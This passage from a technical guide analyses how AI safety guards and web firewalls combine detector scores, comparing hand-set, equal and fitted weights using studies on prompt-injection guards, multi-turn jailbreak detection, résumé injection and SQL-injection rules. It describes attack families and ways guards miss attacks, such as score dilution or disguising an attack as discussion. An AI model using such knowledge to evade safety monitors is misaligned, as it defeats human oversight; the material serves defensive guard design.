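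*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) works out when this cannot happen for detectors that return only 0 or 1. A weighted sum makes the same decisions as a rule that stops a request when any detector fires only if its threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. With a higher threshold, the detector with the smallest weight could fire alone without stopping the request. The invented guard would need a threshold of 0.15 or lower, so a topic sensitivity score of 1 would be enough by itself to stop a request.

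Zabolotnii found the problem in a vendor's introductory example, which quarantines a message when the sum of three probabilities, weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, reaches 0.6. A message with a 0.85 probability of asking for login credentials scores only 0.38 if the other two probabilities are zero. Zabolotnii then applied the same weights to file changes proposed by a coding agent. The guard let through 56 of 63 constructed changes that it should have blocked. With the weights reassigned and the threshold lowered to 0.05, it let none of them through and blocked 2 of 87 harmless changes, exactly matching the rule that blocks a change if any detector fires.

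So the misses happened because the threshold was too high for the weights, not because the scores were added. But Zabolotnii chose the better settings in hindsight, and the detectors rarely misfired on these constructed cases. With noisier detectors, such a low threshold would produce as many false alarms as the any-detector-fires rule.

Teams can check for compensation by setting one detector's score to the worst possible value and all the others to no risk. Cloudera's guard uses scores where higher is safer, up to 100, and blocks anything below a threshold of 70 to 75, depending on the judge. If the total is a weighted average, a user message that scores 0 for prompt injection safety and 100 for everything else gets 60, so the guard blocks it. If the prompt injection safety score is 30 instead, the message gets 72 and passes at a threshold of 70.

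### Overrides and dominant findings

The simplest remedy is an override rule, which sets a minimum total whenever a specified condition holds. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response*, use one to detect web users who reach records or functions they have no right to use:

total risk = the larger of the weighted sum and the highest minimum among the triggered conditions

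Each condition combines several pieces of evidence, such as a sensitive operation on a record the user has no confirmed history of accessing. In a test with 1,000 violations and 1,000 normal requests, removing the overrides cut the detection rate from 99.8% to 58.6%. The false-positive rate was zero either way, but scripts generated all the traffic. On a real website, an employee opening a sensitive record for the first time could meet the same condition.

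In the invented guard, an override could set the total to at least 0.50 whenever the classifier's score is 0.95 or more. The total for Request 2, the disguised attack, would rise from 0.44 to 0.50, and the guard would stop it. But the guard would also stop every harmless request that the classifier scores at 0.95 or more. If 0.5% of harmless requests score that high, the guard's false-positive rate can't be lower than 0.5%, whatever the other detectors' scores are.

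Another remedy changes the formula so that the strongest finding dominates. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, looks for hidden instructions in résumés, which applicants can use to manipulate an AI screener. Each finding has a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects its severity. The risk score r starts at the largest weight, and each further finding, in descending order of weight w, updates it:

new r = r + w × (1 − r) / 2

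Each further finding raises the score by only part of the remaining distance to 1. Barach's reason is that wrongly flagging a real applicant is itself harmful, so many weak findings should not add up to a serious accusation. A document that scores 0.70 or more is labeled malicious, and one that scores from 0.30 up to 0.70 is labeled suspicious.

To apply this to the invented guard, suppose the largest possible finding is 0.9 for the classifier, 0.5 for the pattern matcher, 0.4 for the encoding detector and 0.2 for topic sensitivity. These values don't have to add up to 1, so the classifier can pass the threshold alone. Multiplying each by the detector's score gives:

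| | Findings in descending order | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1 (teacher) | 0.54, 0.50, 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Request 2 (disguised attack) | 0.855, 0.16 | 0.87 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the guard would now stop the disguised attack and let the teacher's request through. But that outcome depends on the four chosen values. If the pattern matcher's largest finding were 0.8, request 1 would score 0.86 and the guard would stop it too.

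Weak findings still add up under this formula, but more slowly than in a plain sum. Three findings of 0.3 give 0.49 instead of 0.90, but seven give 0.74, which is enough for the malicious label. In a test on synthetic résumés, Barach's detector flagged 68 of 72 manipulated ones and none of 32 clean ones. Barach says the weights were "chosen by construction" rather than calibrated on labelled production data, and advises operators to tune them.

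## When fixed weights do as well as fitted ones

Barach's advice to tune the weights assumes that tuning would improve them. Psychologists have compared fitted weights with much cruder ones since the 1970s, and the cruder weights have often predicted new cases as well or better. Two studies from 2026, one on AI agents and one on robots, had similar results.

### Equal weights in psychology

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares people's predictions of an outcome from a few measurements with predictions from weighted sums of those measurements. The weights are inferred from the people's predictions, chosen at random, set equal, or fitted to known outcomes by regression. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes.

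| Prediction | People's judgement | Weights inferred from judgements | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
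| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

In the psychosis example, 29 clinical psychologists judged 861 psychiatric patients from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. In the grades example, graduate students judged the grades of 90 other graduate students from ten measurements each, such as test scores and peer ratings. The faculty ratings covered 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, and the predictors were their admission test scores, their undergraduate grades and how selective their college was. The admissions committee supplied the human judgements, but its ratings were usable for only 23 of these students. In the last example, experimenters gave each ellipse a value calculated from its size, shape and greyness.

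To test random weights, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan standardised the measurements and fixed each one's direction in advance, so that a higher value counted as evidence for the outcome. They then drew 10,000 random sets of positive weights for each example. On average, these weights did at least as well as people's judgement in every example.

Equal weights beat fitted ones for grades and for faculty ratings. These are only two independent results, because both grade rows concern the same 90 students. The ellipse example is weak evidence because the experimenters' formula treated all three properties alike, so equal weights were bound to do well. Fitted weights were clearly better for psychosis. This example is also the closest to a guard's task, because it had a yes-or-no outcome and by far the largest sample.

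Sample size explains much of this pattern. According to Dawes, a regression may need 15 or 20 cases per measurement before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The psychosis data had 78 cases per measurement and the grades data had nine. For the faculty ratings, the researchers fitted the weights to half of the students, or about 18 per measurement, where either method could do better.

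Fitting may not help even when the outcome is yes-or-no. In another study that Dawes discusses, bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and they classified 74% correctly. Fitted linear models classified about 78% correctly. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, which is only about one firm more than the fitted models.

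Equal weights beat the weights inferred from people's judgements in every row, which is a useful warning for a team that sets weights by hand. The judges were predicting individual cases, not deliberately choosing weights, so a team that reasons carefully about each detector might do better. Still, equal weights are a sensible default, and a team should have a reason for departing from them.

Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to measure but bad at combining the measurements. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did.

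### Why the weights often matter so little

Different weights often produce nearly the same sum. Take two standardised features whose correlation is r. One sum gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.5 each. The correlation between the two sums is:

√((0.5 + 0.5r) / (0.58 + 0.42r))

If the features correlate at 0.5, this is √(0.75 / 0.79), or 0.97. It is 0.93 if they are uncorrelated and √(0.25 / 0.37), or 0.82, if they correlate at −0.5. Moving weight from one feature to the other changes the combined score little when the two rise and fall together, but the score depends more on the weights when one feature is high and the other is low.

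Two classifiers trained on similar jailbreaks will usually agree, so their relative weights may hardly matter. But the scores of a pattern matcher and an encoding detector could be negatively correlated among attacks, because encoding a phrase hides it from the pattern matcher. In that case, the weights determine which attacks the guard catches.

The choice of weights can matter more when there are more features. If every pair of features correlates at 0.5, an equally weighted sum of two features correlates at 0.87 or more with any other sum that uses no negative weights. With four features, that minimum falls to 0.79. Both minimums occur when the other sum puts all its weight on one feature.

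Fitted weights also have sampling error, so a different set of training cases would have produced different weights. Suppose two features correlate at 0.5 and the best weights for predicting a numerical outcome are 0.35 and 0.15, again a ratio of 7 to 3. With these weights, the features explain 20% of the variance in the outcome. The true difference between the weights is 0.20, but a regression on 60 cases would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.23. In roughly a fifth of such samples, the regression would give the less useful feature the larger weight.

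On new cases, weights fitted to 60 cases would lose an average of about 7% of the explained variance (squared correlation), while equal weights would lose only 5%. With 600 training cases, the loss from fitting would fall to about 0.7%, but the loss from equal weights would stay at 5% because it doesn't depend on the amount of training data.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argues that equal weights predict nearly as well as even the true best weights. For standardised, uncorrelated features, replacing a best weight β with another weight a lowers the explained share of the outcome's variance by (β − a)². Wainer supposes that the best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 and replaces them all with 0.5. He calculates an expected loss of k/96 for k features, but the correct figure is k/48, so with three features the expected loss is about 6% of the variance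 rather than 3%.

Rozeboom (1979) also found that no more than three features can meet Wainer's assumptions. An uncorrelated feature explains β² of the variance, and β² averages 0.27 over Wainer's range, so four features would on average explain 108% of it. A weaker version of the argument survives, in which equal weights lose about 8% of the variance that the best weights explain under these assumptions. But the assumptions allow the largest weight to be at most three times the smallest, and a guard with one excellent detector and several poor ones could easily exceed that.

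Wainer also draws on a 1975 analysis by Einhorn and Hogarth, who pointed out that equal weights require no data to set and that outliers in the training sample can't distort them. As a result, equal weights often predict new cases better than fitted ones and are almost never much worse. Einhorn and Hogarth still favoured fitted weights when a large sample shows that the true weights are unequal. Wainer disagreed, arguing that the loss from equal weights is small even when the true weights are known.

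### A comparison from AI agents

In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and fitted weights in AI security, though not in a guard. They studied systems in which several AI agents send each other messages, and ranked the channels between agents by how much damage a false message on each would do. A defender who can't monitor every channel can start with the highest-ranked ones.

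Their score uses eight features. Six describe the channel's place in the network, such as how many of the shortest routes between agents pass through it. The other two come from test runs without an attack and measure how far the system's accuracy drops when the researchers remove the channel or blank out its messages. The researchers convert every feature except a yes-or-no one to a rank among the system's channels. They then reverse the three features that should lower the risk, such as the number of other agents that send messages to the receiver, and average all eight with equal weights.

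For comparison, the researchers fitted a regularised logistic regression to the same eight features. Its training data came from simulated attacks, in which they replaced the messages on one channel with plausible falsehoods. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The comparison used 20 invented customer-service cases, three language models and five network layouts. The researchers tested the regression on layouts and model families held out of its training data.

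Coverage is the share of successful attacks that entered through a monitored channel. Coverage-AUC summarises this over every possible number of monitored channels, and a random order would score about 0.5. The fixed average scored 0.650 and the regression scored 0.630, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.585 to 0.672. Since 0.650 is well inside that interval, the difference could easily be chance. The regression scored 0.641 with only the two features from test runs and 0.473 with only the six network features.

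Li and colleagues claim that fitting required attack labels and didn't generalise better in their settings, but they say this doesn't prove it is inherently worse. The regression also had little data to learn from. The five layouts have 41 channels in total, or 123 across the three models, but a channel's place in the network is largely the same whichever model the agents use. Holding out one layout left only four for training.

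Better weights couldn't have added much. When the defender monitored 10% of the channels, the fixed average covered 33.9% of successful attacks. Ranking the channels by the actual attack results, which no choice of weights could beat, covered 39.6%, only 5.7 percentage points more.

The fixed average needed no attack labels for its weights, but the researchers used them to choose its features. They rejected two candidates because adding them either did little to improve attack coverage or reduced it.

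### A comparison from robotics

*SPARC* (2026) describes a system that processes recordings of robots and marks the object that each robot handled. A recording usually contains between 5 and 25 candidate objects. The system scores each one from its motion while the gripper is closed (A), an object detector's confidence (D), its closeness to the gripper (P) and a penalty for overlapping with the robot itself (Π):

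score = 0.5A + (0.75 − 0.15P)D + 0.3P − Π

The candidate with the highest score becomes the label. The researchers set the weights by hand on a validation set and froze them before testing. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a candidate is the right object, using 443 examples from the same validation set, with 5,695 candidates. The table compares the hand-set weights with the regression on new recordings, including some from datasets the researchers had not used for tuning or fitting.

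| | Hand-tuned rule | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Correct object, all 1,256 test examples | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| Correct object, 424 examples from unfamiliar datasets | 83.5% | 80.9% |
| Share of labels kept at 90% accuracy, all examples | 77.6% | 75.0% |
| Share of labels kept at 90% accuracy, unfamiliar datasets | 86.3% | 84.9% |

The hand-tuned rule found the right object in about 16 more examples than the regression, and about 11 of those came from the unfamiliar datasets. On the other 832 examples, the two methods performed almost equally well.

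The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the two formulas differ in form. The hand-tuned rule gives the detector's confidence less weight when the object is close to the gripper. A regression that only adds up the four features can't reproduce this interaction. The researchers suggest this is one reason the regression scored lower.

Another of their tests casts doubt on that explanation. With a constant weight for the detector's confidence, the hand-tuned rule still found the right object in 80.3% of examples. The researchers also mention that the overlap penalty is smaller when the object and the gripper are at different depths, but their definition of the penalty already includes this adjustment, so the regression should have received it too. Another possible reason is that the regression learned to judge each candidate separately, while the researchers tuned the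 rule to pick the best candidate in each recording.

The exact weights made little difference to accuracy. The researchers tried 243 combinations of weights close to the chosen one, and accuracy on the validation set stayed between 81.5% and 85.3%. They also searched for the combination with the best ranking on the validation set. Its accuracy on the test set was 80.3%, compared with 80.2% for the original weights.

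### When fixed weights are a reasonable choice

These comparisons used few features, mostly between 3 and 11, and people had chosen each one because they expected it to be informative. Most guards also use a few features chosen this way. Anthropic's best pair of detectors, described earlier, did almost as well with equal weights as with tuned ones.

Each feature's direction also has to be right. If two standardised features should both raise the total but someone gives one a minus sign, the resulting sum has zero correlation with the correct, equally weighted sum. Wainer recommends discarding any feature whose direction is unknown. The direction is obvious for most detectors, but topic sensitivity could be an exception. On a security training platform, most requests about attacks might come from legitimate students, while real attackers avoid the subject.

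In most of the cases where fixed weights did well, the training data was also scarce or unlike the test data. The grades data had only nine students per measurement, the agent study used unfamiliar network layouts, and the robot study's gap came mostly from unfamiliar datasets. A new guard is in a similar position if it has no labels or faces a kind of attack missing from its training data. The situation is different for a guard with thousands of labelled requests from its own traffic, and the next section describes web firewall tests in which fitted weights did better.

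Most of the outcomes in Dawes's table were also numerical, and he measured success by correlation. Remus and Jenicke objected that correlation doesn't account for some mistakes being worse than others. Dawes replied that most social decisions involve choosing the best of a group, such as the best applicants for a fixed number of places, so a good ranking is what matters. For a guard with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, only the very top of the ranking matters.

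Two sums can be closely correlated overall and still give their highest scores to different requests. If two sums are normally distributed and correlate at 0.97, as in the earlier example, about 7% of the requests in the top half of one fall outside the top half of the other. For the top 0.1%, the figure is about 30%. Real guard scores are rarely normal, so the exact figures will differ.

The robot study found the same contrast. Across a wider range of 1,200 weight combinations, accuracy on the validation set varied by 7 percentage points, but the share of labels that could be kept at 90% accuracy varied by 18 points. On the test set, removing the detector's confidence from the score reduced accuracy by 4.2 points but cut the share of labels kept by 35.4 points. If equal and fitted weights give a guard the same AUROC, the team should still compare their detection rates at the false-positive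 rate it plans to use.

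## When hand-set weights become a liability

Fixed weights did well in those comparisons partly because there were few features and people had checked that each one had the right sign. Guards often stop meeting those conditions as teams add a detector after each incident. The new detectors overlap with the old ones, and nobody revisits the weights.

### Double counting

Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of attacks and misfire on 5% of harmless requests, and 1% of all requests are attacks. Before either detector fires, the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. One firing multiplies the odds by 80/5, or 16, which gives a probability of 14%.

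If both detectors fire, the probability of an attack depends on how the detectors are related. They are conditionally independent if one detector's result doesn't help predict the other's, either among attacks or among harmless requests. If so, the second firing multiplies the odds by 16 again, and the probability rises to 72%. If the second detector always gives the same result as the first, its firing adds no evidence and the probability stays at 14%.

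A hand-set sum gives both situations the same score. With a weight of 0.30 for each detector, that score is 0.60, so a guard with a threshold of 0.50 stops the request. Of every 100 such stops, 28 are mistakes when the detectors are independent and 86 are mistakes when one copies the other.

Most real pairs of detectors fall in between. If both detectors fire together on 70% of attacks and 2% of harmless requests, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of 35 when both fire, and the probability is 26%.

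Detectors built on language models are likely to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Using different vendors may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different vendors agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong.

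But detectors don't always overlap. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched records of computer activity for signs of an attack. In one part of the test they produced 37 distinct false positives, only one of which came from more than one model. A team therefore has to measure the overlap between its own detectors.

The simplest way to check whether two detectors are double counting is to count how often both fire on requests known to be harmless. Among 10,000 such requests, two independent detectors with false-positive rates of 5% would both fire on about 25, while two copies of the same detector would both fire on 500. The team should count attacks separately, because two good detectors agree in mixed traffic partly because both respond to attacks, and that agreement isn't evidence of double counting.

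### False positives from added detectors

Adding detectors can raise the false-positive rate even if none of them overlap. Suppose each detector fires on 2% of harmless requests, the detectors are independent, and the guard blocks a request when at least two detectors fire on it. With ten detectors, the guard blocks 1.6% of harmless requests. With twenty, it blocks 6.0%.

| Number of rules | Harmless requests blocked after two hits | Harmless requests blocked after three hits |
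|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 19.0% | 4.6% |

The false-positive rate grows faster than the number of rules because any two rules can cause a block, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 with ten rules to 190 with twenty. Requiring three hits lowers the rate, but the guard then misses every attack that matches only two rules.

When a block needs two hits, overlap between rules increases the number of harmless requests blocked. If the ten rules were five pairs of copies, every rule that fired would fire alongside its copy, and the guard would block 9.6% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% if the rules were independent. Overlap has the opposite effect when a single hit is enough to block. Ten independent rules would then block 18.3% of harmless requests, while five pairs of copies would block only 9.6%.

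*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often seven jailbreak defences refused benign prompts, both separately and together. Run separately, the worst defence refused 39% of the prompts, and at least one of the seven refused 60%. That second figure would have been 81% if the refusals were independent, so the defences often refused the same prompts. But when the researchers ran all seven together, the system refused 83%, because the defences interacted. On a separate set of benign traffic, it refused 99.5%. Measuring each detector alone can therefore understate the combined system's false positive rate.

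Modern safety classifiers can overlap much less than this. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that classify harmful requests, together flagged 1.8% of the harmless requests, close to the 2.0% expected if their errors were independent.

To check whether a threshold still suits the number of detectors, an operator can compare the false-positive rate before and after adding each batch. If the rate rises every time while the threshold stays the same, the threshold is out of date.

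### A test on web firewall rules

Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *ModSec-Learn*, tested what happens to hand-set weights as rules are added. They used ModSecurity, an open-source web firewall, with the Core Rule Set's 60 rules for SQL injection. These rules carry the severity points described earlier, and each step up the four paranoia levels turns on more of them.

The researchers recorded which rules each request triggered as a list of zeros and ones. Eight of the 60 rules never fired on the training data, which left 52 features. They trained several models on 40,000 requests and tested them on another 10,000. Both sets were half attacks and half harmless requests. They also tried every possible threshold for the hand-set points, so the result doesn't depend on the default threshold of 5. The table shows the detection rate when each method flags 1% of harmless requests.

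| Paranoia level | Rules turned on | Hand-set points | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.50% | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.45% | 99.34% | 99.41% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.55% | 99.35% | 99.45% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.55% | 99.35% | 99.45% |

With hand-set points, adding rules made the firewall worse at detecting attacks. When an added rule often misfires, the threshold has to rise to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, and attacks that match only a few rules then score below the threshold. The regression improved with the same added rules because it could give unreliable ones less weight.

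The random forest, a model that can learn how rules interact, did only 0.1 percentage points better than the regression. A weighted sum was therefore good enough for this task, and the main problem was the weights.

Scano and colleagues report that their method improves detection by more than 45%, which is a relative gain over the worst hand-set result. The regression raised detection from 68.55% to 99.35%, a gain of 30.8 percentage points, or 45% of 68.55, and the random forest gained slightly more. Most operators would care more about the comparison with the default rule set, which caught 92.50% of attacks. The regression caught 6.85 points more than that, which is still a large improvement because it cuts missed attacks from about 375 of 5,000 to about 33.

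With the smallest rule set, every method reached 92.50%, probably because the remaining 7.5% of attacks triggered none of the 20 rules. No choice of weights can separate those attacks from harmless requests that also triggered nothing. A team that runs only the default rules would have gained nothing from fitting weights on this data.

One version of the regression gave 18 rules a weight of zero. Scano and colleagues conclude that these rules are unnecessary, but a rule can get zero because another rule already covers the same attacks, or because the data contains too few of the attacks it was written for. Removing the eight rules that never fired could also leave the firewall open to a rare attack.

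Some rules received negative weights, which means that after accounting for the other rules, a match was more typical of harmless requests. CRS's severity levels can't assign negative weights, because every match adds at least 2 points.

The test has several weaknesses. Scano and colleagues split the data at random, and many of the attacks came from public collections or from SQLmap, a tool that generates SQL injections. Close variants of one attack could therefore appear in both the training and test data. The harmless requests came mostly from a different source, so the regression may also have learned differences between the sources. The test also used equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, which is unrealistic. With one attack per thousand requests, the same firewall would raise about ten false alarms for every attack it caught.

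### Later tests of the same method

The same ten researchers repeated the comparison on two datasets in *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2025). The first was a new sample of the original data. The second combined harmless queries from a restricted SQL grammar with attacks from security testing tools. The table again gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Paranoia level | Original data, hand-set | Original data, regression | Second dataset, hand-set | Second dataset, regression |
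|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.80% | 92.80% | 63.85% | 69.40% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 99.46% | 66.82% | 83.00% |
| 3 | 75.71% | 99.46% | 61.00% | 86.64% |
| 4 | 75.71% | 99.46% | 61.00% | 86.60% |

On the second dataset, fitting the weights helped even with the smallest rule set, and the best regression beat the best hand-set result by almost 20 points. On the original data, the hand-set result at level 2 was 10 points higher than in the first study, so the drop itself is more certain than its size.

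Floris and colleagues also tested attacks that a program had rewritten to lower the firewall's score, using up to 2,000 queries per attack. With all rules on, the hand-set points caught 30.85% of these attacks in the original data and 39.12% in the second dataset. The regression was harder to evade, catching 88.89% and 60.62%, but some attacks still got past it.

An independent test supports the result for the default configuration but does not cover fitted weights. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), ModSecurity with the default rules missed 109 of 901 SQL injections generated by the security scanner Burp, a detection rate of 87.9%.

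### Weights on the wrong signals

A guard with few detectors can also fail if the weights favour the wrong ones. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tested equal weights by ranking each request against harmless traffic on two monitors and averaging the ranks. In all six pairs that included Llama Guard 3, averaging missed more harmful requests than flagging a request when either monitor fired, at the same 1% false-positive rate, because Llama Guard 3's weak rankings diluted the stronger monitor's.

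Mishra and colleagues provide a more detailed case. Their framework looks for Conversational Risk Accumulation, in which a conversation becomes harmful over several turns although each turn looks acceptable. It combines three signals:

- Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject (default weight 0.35).
- Information accumulation measures how much sensitive detail the model has disclosed about people, organisations and other entities (0.45).
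- The compliance signal measures whether the model's refusals are becoming less frequent (0.20).

The researchers say they calibrated the default weights on synthetic trajectories. They then tested them on 2,000 synthetic conversations from five attack families, half of them harmful. Every conversation had eight user turns, so length could not help identify the harmful ones. On the held-out test conversations, the default weights had an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than chance.

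A grid search, which tries many combinations of weights and keeps the best, raised this to 0.784. The search used labelled validation data, so the weights were no longer hand-set. The compliance signal, which had the smallest default weight, received 0.95. Information accumulation received 0.05 and drift received zero. Mishra and colleagues say every weight in the search had to be at least 0.05, so either that statement or the reported zero for drift must be wrong.

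Giving nearly all the weight to the compliance signal is also questionable. The signal relies on a list of refusal phrases, and it matched Llama Guard 3's labels in only 11.5% of 200 samples. Some disagreement is natural because Llama Guard 3 rates harm, not compliance. But the high weight may reflect wording that the synthetic conversations share, and it might not carry over to real ones.

Results for the separate attack families show why the default weights failed:

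| Attack family | AUROC, default weighted sum | AUROC, drift alone |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a forbidden request into fragments | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| Gradually wearing down refusals | 0.997 | 0.963 |
| Collecting facts about a target | 0.417 | 0.204 |
| Establishing a persona first | 0.268 | 0.653 |
| Hiding a request among long harmless turns | 0.255 | 0.792 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless conversations tend to score higher than attacks. Drift alone tends to rank attacks above harmless conversations in four families, but below them in fact collection. In the last two families, drift ranks conversations correctly but the full sum ranks them backwards, so at least one of the other signals must be misleading there. No fixed sign for drift is right for all five families, and refitting the same weighted sum can only find a compromise. The text did contain enough information to separate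 attacks from harmless conversations, since Llama Guard 3 scored at least 0.979 on every family when given the full transcripts.

The default weights did even worse on conversations written by people. In a test with 750 attacks and 132 harmless chats, all with three user turns, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.083. Reversing its sign would give 0.917, but that would be a poor fix because the attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, and the score may only reflect differences between the collections.

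Information accumulation is a more likely cause than drift, which Mishra and colleagues blame. It has the largest default weight, and ordinary chats can mention many people and places. Drift responds to any change of subject, but drift alone scored 0.616 in a similar test with the same attacks and 222 harmless chats.

A negative weight can also be deliberate. The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds 0.9 for terms linked to malware, weapons and similar dangers. It subtracts 1.0 when a prompt discusses system prompts or prompt injection without other evidence of an attack. A rule like this could help the teacher in request 1, who was only quoting an attack phrase. But attackers could present a real attack as a discussion to get the deduction, so the rule's safety depends on how well the detector finds other evidence of an attack.

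### How to find the problem

A team can look for these failures with a few hundred stored requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Measuring very low false-positive rates requires a larger harmless sample.

**Remove one detector at a time.** After each removal, the team should reset the threshold to give the same false-positive rate, then compare detection rates overall and for each type of attack. Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test, measured by AUROC, on an earlier benchmark with three attack families:

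| Signals in the sum | All families | Fact collection only |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.598 | 0.159 |
| Without drift | 0.672 | 0.678 |
| Without information accumulation | 0.629 | 0.000 |
| Without the compliance signal | 0.598 | 0.159 |

Mishra and colleagues attribute the backwards ranking for fact collection to the information accumulation signal. The harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised their names more readily than those of the fictional targets. But removing the information accumulation signal made the ranking worse, and removing the drift signal corrected it.

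Removing the compliance signal changed nothing, although the later search gave it a weight of 0.95. Scaling may explain part of the discrepancy. The framework converts a flat refusal trend to 0.5, so if most trends are nearly flat, the scores barely vary and a weight of 0.20 has almost no effect.

Removing detectors one at a time can miss double counting. If two detectors are copies, removing just one may not change the guard's performance, so each looks unnecessary even if removing both would let attacks through. Testing every combination avoids this. *WAPP* (2026), which learns firewall rules from live traffic, uses seven signals to keep poisoned records out of its training data. It tested all 128 combinations and calculated each signal's Shapley value, its average contribution over every order in which the signals could be added. A minimum frequency for accepted values contributed most,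 at 0.149. Twenty detectors would have over a million combinations, so testing a larger guard would require sampling them.

The team can compare each weight with the evidence by dividing the detector's detection rate by its false-positive rate and taking the logarithm, as in the earlier example of bioweapon and scam-link detectors. The figures below for the four-detector guard are invented, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit.

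| Detector | Hand-set weight | Attacks hit | Harmless requests hit | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | 0.30 | 30% | 1% | 30 | 3.4 |
| Classifier | 0.40 | 70% | 2% | 35 | 3.6 |
| Encoding detector | 0.15 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 4.6 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.15 | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.7 |

The encoding detector and topic sensitivity have the same weight, but a hit from the encoding detector is much stronger evidence of a harmful request. A ratio below 1 would mean that a detector fires more often on harmless requests than on harmful ones, so its weight may have the wrong sign. This comparison treats each detector separately, so it can help find a bad weight but shouldn't be used to choose new ones.

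The team can halve and double each weight in turn, reset the threshold to keep the same false-positive rate, and count how many decisions change. If few change, the exact weight matters little. In the invented guard, request 1 scores higher than request 2, the disguised attack, only while the pattern matcher's weight is above 0.17. Halving that weight from 0.30 to 0.15 would reverse their order, so the team should check it against labelled requests first.

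To find which detectors cause false positives, the team can take each harmless request that the guard stopped, subtract each detector's contribution in turn, and see whether the total falls below the threshold. Removing either the pattern matcher's contribution or the classifier's alone would have let Request 1 pass, so the mistake needed both. Removing topic sensitivity would leave 0.54, still enough to stop the request. If the same pair appears in a large share of the mistakes, the team should check it for double counting.

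**Manual exceptions accumulate.** When a rule keeps blocking legitimate users, operators often switch it off for a particular page or customer. *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018) reported that the Core Rule Set's false-positive rate could approach 40% in some cases, and that people had to tune the rules by hand for each application. That figure is old, but the number of exceptions per rule is still a useful warning. If one rule accounts for most of them, its weight is probably too high for the site's traffic. Each exception also removes protection from part of the site, so as the list grows, the detection rate can fall even while the number of complaints stays acceptable. The blocked requests behind the exceptions are worth keeping, because once someone confirms they were harmless, they can serve as labelled examples for a regression.

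## Fitting a logistic regression to the same scores

A team with labelled requests can estimate all the weights together, so each detector's weight accounts for what the other detectors already cover. With a handful of detectors and a few thousand requests, the fit takes seconds. Most of the work is preparing the data and checking the result.

### The procedure

The data is a table with one row per request. Each row holds the normalised scores, a flag for any missing score, a label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the date and the source. Rows for attacks also hold the attack family, such as encoded requests or role-play. The scores have to come from the detector versions that the guard will run.

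The team then splits the rows into training data for estimating the coefficients, validation data for choosing the settings, and test data for measuring the result. A random split can put close variants of one attack in all three sets, which may have inflated the regression's results in the web firewall tests. It is safer to keep each attack family in one set and take the test data from the most recent weeks.

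In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) did part of this for a guard that screens web pages for planted instructions before a language model reads them. They used nine categories of instruction for training, three for validation and 13 others for testing. But the same four tricks for making a page rank highly in search appeared in all three sets, so the test doesn't cover new tricks.

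The harmless requests should also come from more than one source. In *Combining Bayesian and Rule Score Learning*, Seewald fitted a logistic regression to the results of SpamAssassin, an open-source email filter that adds up points from several hundred rules. The training data was 1,176 legitimate messages and 1,611 spam messages from Seewald's own mailbox. On newer mail from the same mailbox, the regression had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 8.6% for SpamAssassin's default points. Neither flagged any of the 109 legitimate messages in that test, so testing on Seewald's mail alone would have missed the regression's extra false positives on other people's mail. On about 3,000 legitimate messages from three colleagues, the regression flagged about 56 and the default points about 10. Some of the increase may come from a stricter cut-off, because Seewald didn't compare the two at the same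 false-positive rate.

Fitting means finding the coefficients and intercept that minimise the log-loss, usually with a penalty on large coefficients:

loss = average of [−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ(β₁² + β₂² + … + βₙ²)

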